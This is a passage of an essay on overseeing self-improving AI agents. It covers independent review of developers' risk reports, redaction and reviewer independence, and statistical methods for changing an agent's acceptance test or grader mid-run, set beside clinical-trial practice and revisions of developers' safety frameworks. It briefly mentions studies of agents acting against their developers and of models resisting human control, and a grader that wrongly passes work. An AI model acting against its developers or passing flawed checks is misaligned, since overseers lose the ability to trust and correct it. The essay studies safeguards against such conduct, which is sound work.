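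How much a review must conceal also depends on its subject. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR needed the companies' approval to release non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Evidence about how agents misbehave may be easier to publish than evidence about how a company speeds up model training.

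Speed is a harder problem. METR's November review of the August risk report covered the models that existed on 15 July, 113 days earlier. If Anthropic really was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in about seven months. A full outside review before every internal change would therefore be impractical. Giving reviewers continuous access would shorten the delay, and they could examine in detail only changes that affect permissions, safeguards or how the next model is trained.

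Few people have the expertise to review AI developers, and many of them have worked at AI companies or know people who do. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave a panel that doesn't know which data to request. The FDA's approach to monitoring committees, which is to exclude only people with serious conflicts of interest, is a reasonable model. A levy on all developers can fund the reviewer, so that no single company can withdraw the money after a bad report.

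### Full access with limited publication

A reviewer could see all the evidence but publish only conclusions. This can work well for a narrow question with an agreed method. If the coding agent's reviewer reports that the current version beat the original by nine points on 2,200 hidden tasks, readers learn a lot without seeing the tasks. It works less well for questions such as why research has accelerated, because the answer depends on how the reviewer interprets conflicting evidence.

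Cotra points out that if evaluators publish only a general verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether they investigated well, and a company can more easily choose a friendly evaluator. METR's November report is somewhat better because it lists the kinds of evidence missing and states that the team was not unanimous.

The developer and reviewer could make a redacted report more trustworthy, without revealing secrets, by agreeing before the work begins on the questions, the thresholds and the valid reasons for redaction. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than the developer, could also examine the same evidence and publish a separate conclusion. If the two reviewers disagreed, the public would know that the evidence was open to interpretation, even without seeing it.

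Disclosing the material confidentially to a public body, as Byrne requested, would add democratic scrutiny. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants the US Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. But a parliamentary committee may lack the technical staff to interpret training data, and every additional copy raises the risk of a leak. A government institute could examine the material on the committee's behalf and report whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

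Redactions could also expire. A training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years, and if the full report were published then, readers could still see whether the reviewer had judged well. To let readers check that the published report is the original, the developer could release a cryptographic fingerprint of it now, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.

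None of these forms of review lets the reviewer stop the developer's work. To allow that, the developer would have to give up some control in advance, for example by agreeing that a new model cannot begin modifying its own training system until the reviewer has confirmed that the required tests took place. A pause of a few days while the reviewer investigates is a small burden. A longer block should require a decision by a public authority, with a right of appeal, because a private evaluator can be wrong and has no democratic mandate to halt a company's work.

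## Changing the rule or the test during a run

The coding agent's protocol fixes the rules before day 1, but the developer may have good reasons to change them before day 100. The tasks may become too easy, the grader may turn out to have a bug, or users may start asking for different work. Whether the limit on false acceptances still holds after a change depends mainly on what the people making the change have already seen. The coding agent's figures are again hypothetical.

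### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example from a trial | Effect on the error limit | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned in advance | Adding patients under a written rule | Holds if the analysis allows for the change | Extending a test to 3,200 tasks when over 25% of the first 700 are discordant pairs |
| Unplanned, before anyone compares the arms | Replacing a measurement that patients can no longer attend | Usually holds | Changing the time limit before any test has produced scores |
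| Unplanned, after someone has compared them | Restricting the trial to the patients who seem to benefit | Fails unless a special method covers the change | Dropping Java tasks because a promising candidate fails them |
| Prompted by outside events | Responding to a safety problem found in another trial | Holds if the trial's own results played no part | Replacing a model that its supplier withdraws |

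FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) describes a planned change in a trial of a drug for severe head injury. The researchers were unsure how patients on placebo would fare, so they planned to check the outcomes of both arms combined. After the check, they raised the sample size from 400 to 450.

The Covid-19 pandemic forced many trials to make unplanned changes. Kunz, Jörgens and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe a British trial of shoulder surgery whose main outcome was a score that staff recorded at a hospital visit. Many patients no longer wanted to attend, so the researchers switched to a questionnaire that patients could complete by post or phone. They made the switch before seeing any interim results. The questionnaire was already a secondary outcome, so they had answers from everyone who had finished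 the trial.

A change made after someone has compared the arms is much harder to defend, because nobody can say what the researchers would have done if the results had been different. FDA strongly discourages sponsors from making such a change without discussing it with the agency first, unless waiting would endanger patients. FDA's draft E20 guideline does not cover these changes.

FDA often accepts changes based entirely on outside information, provided that the sponsor's own results did not influence them.

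### Departing from a planned rule

A monitoring committee may sometimes depart from a planned rule. Under the 2019 guidance, a sponsor that wants to allow this should say so in the plan and list the factors that might justify a departure.

A sponsor can make its futility rule binding or non-binding. Under a non-binding rule, the committee may continue a trial that meets the stopping criteria, and the error limit still holds. A binding rule requires such a trial to stop. This lets the sponsor use a slightly easier threshold for success, because some useless drugs that would have passed by luck never reach the final analysis. If the trial continues anyway, FDA will probably treat it as having failed, whatever the final result. E20 recommends non-binding rules because a committee may need to weigh safety or other outcomes.

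The coding agent has a non-binding rule to stop after 700 tasks if the candidate is behind. Making the rule binding would gain almost nothing, because useless candidates that are behind at that point rarely recover enough to pass such a strict test. The final error allowance could rise only from 0.05% to about 0.0504%.

### Redesigning a test without raising its error rate

The conditional error principle sometimes allows a developer to change the test after seeing some of the results. The conditional error is the probability, given the results so far, that a useless candidate would go on to pass the original test. The developer may replace the rest of the test with a new one if the new test's error rate is no higher than the conditional error.

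Suppose a test has a 2.5% error limit and requires 115 wins in a planned 200 discordant pairs. Halfway through, the conditional error depends on how many pairs the candidate has won.

| Wins in the first 100 pairs | Wins needed in the other 100 | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 0.2% |
| 54 | 61 | 1.8% |
| 58 | 57 | 9.7% |
| 62 | 53 | 30.9% |

The conditional error, averaged over all the first halves a useless candidate might have, equals the original test's error rate. That rate is 2.0% here because wins come in whole numbers. A new second half therefore cannot raise the overall error rate if its own error rate never exceeds the conditional error.

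If the candidate has 54 wins, the developer might decide to collect 300 more pairs instead of 100. The candidate then has to win at least 169 of the 300, which a useless candidate would do 1.6% of the time. If the developer ignored the change and treated all 400 pairs as a single planned test, the candidate would need to win only 167 of the new pairs. A useless candidate would do that 2.8% of the time, more than the 1.8% available.

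*Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020) points out that the principle works even for a trial that planned no interim analysis. The protocol in *Early versus late initiation of renal replacement therapy in critically ill patients*, a trial of when to start dialysis, allowed researchers to use the principle to change the number and timing of later analyses. Each change needed a written amendment and the study committee's agreement.

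A combination test reaches a similar result by fixing in advance how to combine the evidence from two stages. In Fisher's product test, the researchers calculate a separate p-value for each stage and multiply the two. With a total error limit of 2.5%, the candidate passes if the product is at most 0.0038. The 54 wins in the first 100 pairs have a p-value of 0.242, so the second stage needs a p-value of at most 0.0157, which means at least 170 wins if it has 300 pairs. The developer can choose the size of the second stage after seeing the results of the first.

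For a betting test, Brannath and Fischer show that the conditional error is the current wealth multiplied by α. *Adaptive graph-based multiple testing procedures* (Klinglmueller, Posch and Koenig, 2014) extends the conditional error approach to several hypotheses. A gate testing three candidates could use this method to drop one halfway through and still limit the familywise error rate.

These methods work only if the original rule is precise enough to calculate the conditional error from it, so they cannot fix a vague protocol. The new stage must also test the same hypothesis as the old one. If the two stages use different graders, a pass shows only that the candidate is better under at least one of them.

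### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Researchers often change a trial's primary outcome without telling readers. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres, and compared the public registry entries with the published reports for a random sample of 292. A primary outcome changed in 55% of the sample, although many of the changes were minor. In 23%, the researchers added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped it with a secondary one. Of the 161 publications from trials with a change, only two reported it.

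Researchers can edit registry entries, so checking the latest one is not enough. In 14% of the sampled trials, the latest entry matched the publication, and the change was visible only in the registry's history.

Trials with a changed outcome also tend to report better results. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials, and the reported effects were 16% larger on average in those trials. This does not prove that researchers switched outcomes to get better results, and the difference almost disappeared when the analysis excluded trials with more than two groups.

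Journals have been reluctant to correct the record. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials, mostly in secondary or additional outcomes, and sent a correction letter about each trial. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received.

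Publishing the original plan does little good if nobody compares it with the report. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) mentions an experiment in which journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this had no effect on discrepancies. With a self-modifying system, a program can make the comparison every time. The gate can record a fingerprint of the protocol when a test begins and reject the proposed modification if the fingerprint differs at the end.

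### When the test has to change

Four events are especially likely to force a change during a long run.

A benchmark can become too easy during a run. Once the incumbent solves 97% of the tasks, even a perfect candidate can gain only three percentage points, less than the smallest gain that matters under the protocol. The developer can plan for this with a rule to replace the tasks when the incumbent's success rate reaches 90%. Because the rule depends only on the incumbent's score, it does not favour any particular candidate.

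A new base model does not require a new acceptance rule, because the protocol already treats the model as part of the package under test. The developer should test the new model with both the original and the current harness. If a supplier is about to withdraw the old model, the developer should make these comparisons while the old versions still run.

When users start asking for different work, the old results remain valid for the old tasks. Kunz and colleagues describe a pneumonia trial that began to receive Covid patients because its rules did not exclude them. The researchers paused the original study and set up a separate one for Covid within it. A developer can likewise start a separate test for the new kind of task instead of mixing old and new tasks in one test.

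A faulty grader is the most serious case because the gate's earlier decisions may be wrong. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system's evaluation criteria change, a higher score may reflect the new criteria rather than better performance. The remedy is to score the same frozen versions of the system with both the old and new graders.

| Version | Old grader | Corrected grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 48% |
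| Current | 64% | 55% |

Under the corrected grader, the agent has gained seven points over the original version, compared with 12 under the old grader. Comparing the current version's old score with its new one would wrongly suggest that the agent had lost nine points, and comparing the original's old score with the current version's new one would wrongly suggest a gain of only three.

A change that passed the old grader is not guaranteed to pass the corrected one, because the two measure different things. Accepted changes are also more likely than rejected ones to have benefited from the old grader's mistakes, since a mistake in a change's favor makes it more likely to pass.

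If the developer changes the improvement procedure itself, scores from before and after the change can't be compared fairly. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which two copies of the same version continue with equal resources, one under the old procedure and one under the new.

### A grader defect after change 40

Suppose a developer reads the grader's code on day 41 and finds that it counts a task as passed if the hidden checks crash. By then, the gate has tested 40 changes and accepted six, so the agent is on version 6. The run has used 2% of its 5% error budget.

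The gate stops accepting changes while the developer, who has not seen the scores, writes the correction and tests it on programs already known to be right or wrong. The independent reviewers should not choose between corrections, because they have seen the scores and would know which decisions each correction might reverse. They confirm that the developer followed this procedure and decide when the run can restart. The agent takes no part in these decisions.

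If the gate saved the programs that both versions wrote in each test, it can regrade them without running the agent again. Under the old grader, change 3 won 260 tasks and lost 180. The checks had crashed on 30 of those wins, so the corrected count is 230 wins and 180 losses. That gives a z-score of 2.5, below the required 3.3. The other five accepted changes still pass.

Version 2 is therefore the last version in which every change is supported. Versions 4, 5 and 6 each beat the version before, but all of them contain change 3. Deleting that change from version 6 would create a version that nobody has tested. It is simpler to test version 6 directly against version 2 on newly drawn tasks, while the agent uses version 2. If version 6 passes, the agent returns to using it; otherwise, the run continues from version 2.

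Regrading the 34 rejections is less urgent, because a wrongly rejected change leaves the agent no worse than before. If a rejected change passes on regrading, the gate still should not install it, because it was tested against a version of the agent that may no longer be in use. The proposer can resubmit it as a new attempt.

The error budget should carry over, since a new 5% budget would raise the limit for the whole run to 7%. The test of version 6 against version 2 uses one of the 60 remaining 0.05% allowances, leaving 59 for new changes.

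Regrading does not need an extra allowance if the results had no influence on the correction. Each regraded test keeps its 0.05% limit, which now applies to the corrected score. But if the developer found the bug while investigating why a favourite change had failed, the old results helped to determine which bugs the developer looked for and fixed. The regraded results are then only a guide, and the gate should compare version 6 with the original on new tasks.

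If a test of change 41 was under way when the developer found the bug, the gate should abandon the test, count its allowance as used and start again. The conditional error principle does not help, because the corrected grader tests a different hypothesis.

### Revisions of developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have also changed their own rules while developing new models. Their safety frameworks describe which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards those capabilities require.

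| Revision | Main change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | One day before the release of o3 and o4-mini |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to systems that handle model weights | Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard |
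| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and more protection against models that might resist human control | About eight weeks before the release of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and introduced a safety roadmap and regular risk reports | After about a year of internal argument for the change |
| OpenAI, by November 2026 | Added safety cases and a review before staff can use a new model | After a research model gained limited internet access |

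A revision shortly before a release deserves scrutiny, but the timing alone does not prove that the company changed the rule so that the model would pass. If a company released a model every two months, about a quarter of its revisions would by chance fall within the two weeks before a release. The content of the revision is better evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 revisions relaxed some requirements just before a release, while Google DeepMind's mainly added new ones.

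Anthropic's February 2026 revision went furthest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead centres on the roadmap, the risk reports and outside review of them. Anthropic argued that keeping such a commitment while other developers raced ahead would not make the world safer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the company for abandoning earlier commitments.

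*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the policy's drafting, defends the change. It points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

The argument from competition is serious, because if a careful developer stops and less careful ones continue, the most capable models may end up with weaker safeguards. However, competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer. The earlier warning also gave little protection, because Anthropic itself decided whether its competitors' behaviour justified a revision.

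Developers need to learn from experience, because they wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much practice in testing for these risks. Anthropic (2026) says risk governance should be "iterative". But frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to know which rule applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in the August risk report. METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

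A reasonable compromise would let a developer tighten its framework at any time but apply a looser rule only to models whose training began after it published the rule. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks. They could also report how their most capable model fares under both the old and new frameworks. If the model failed the old rule and passed the new one, readers would know that it passed because the rule changed.
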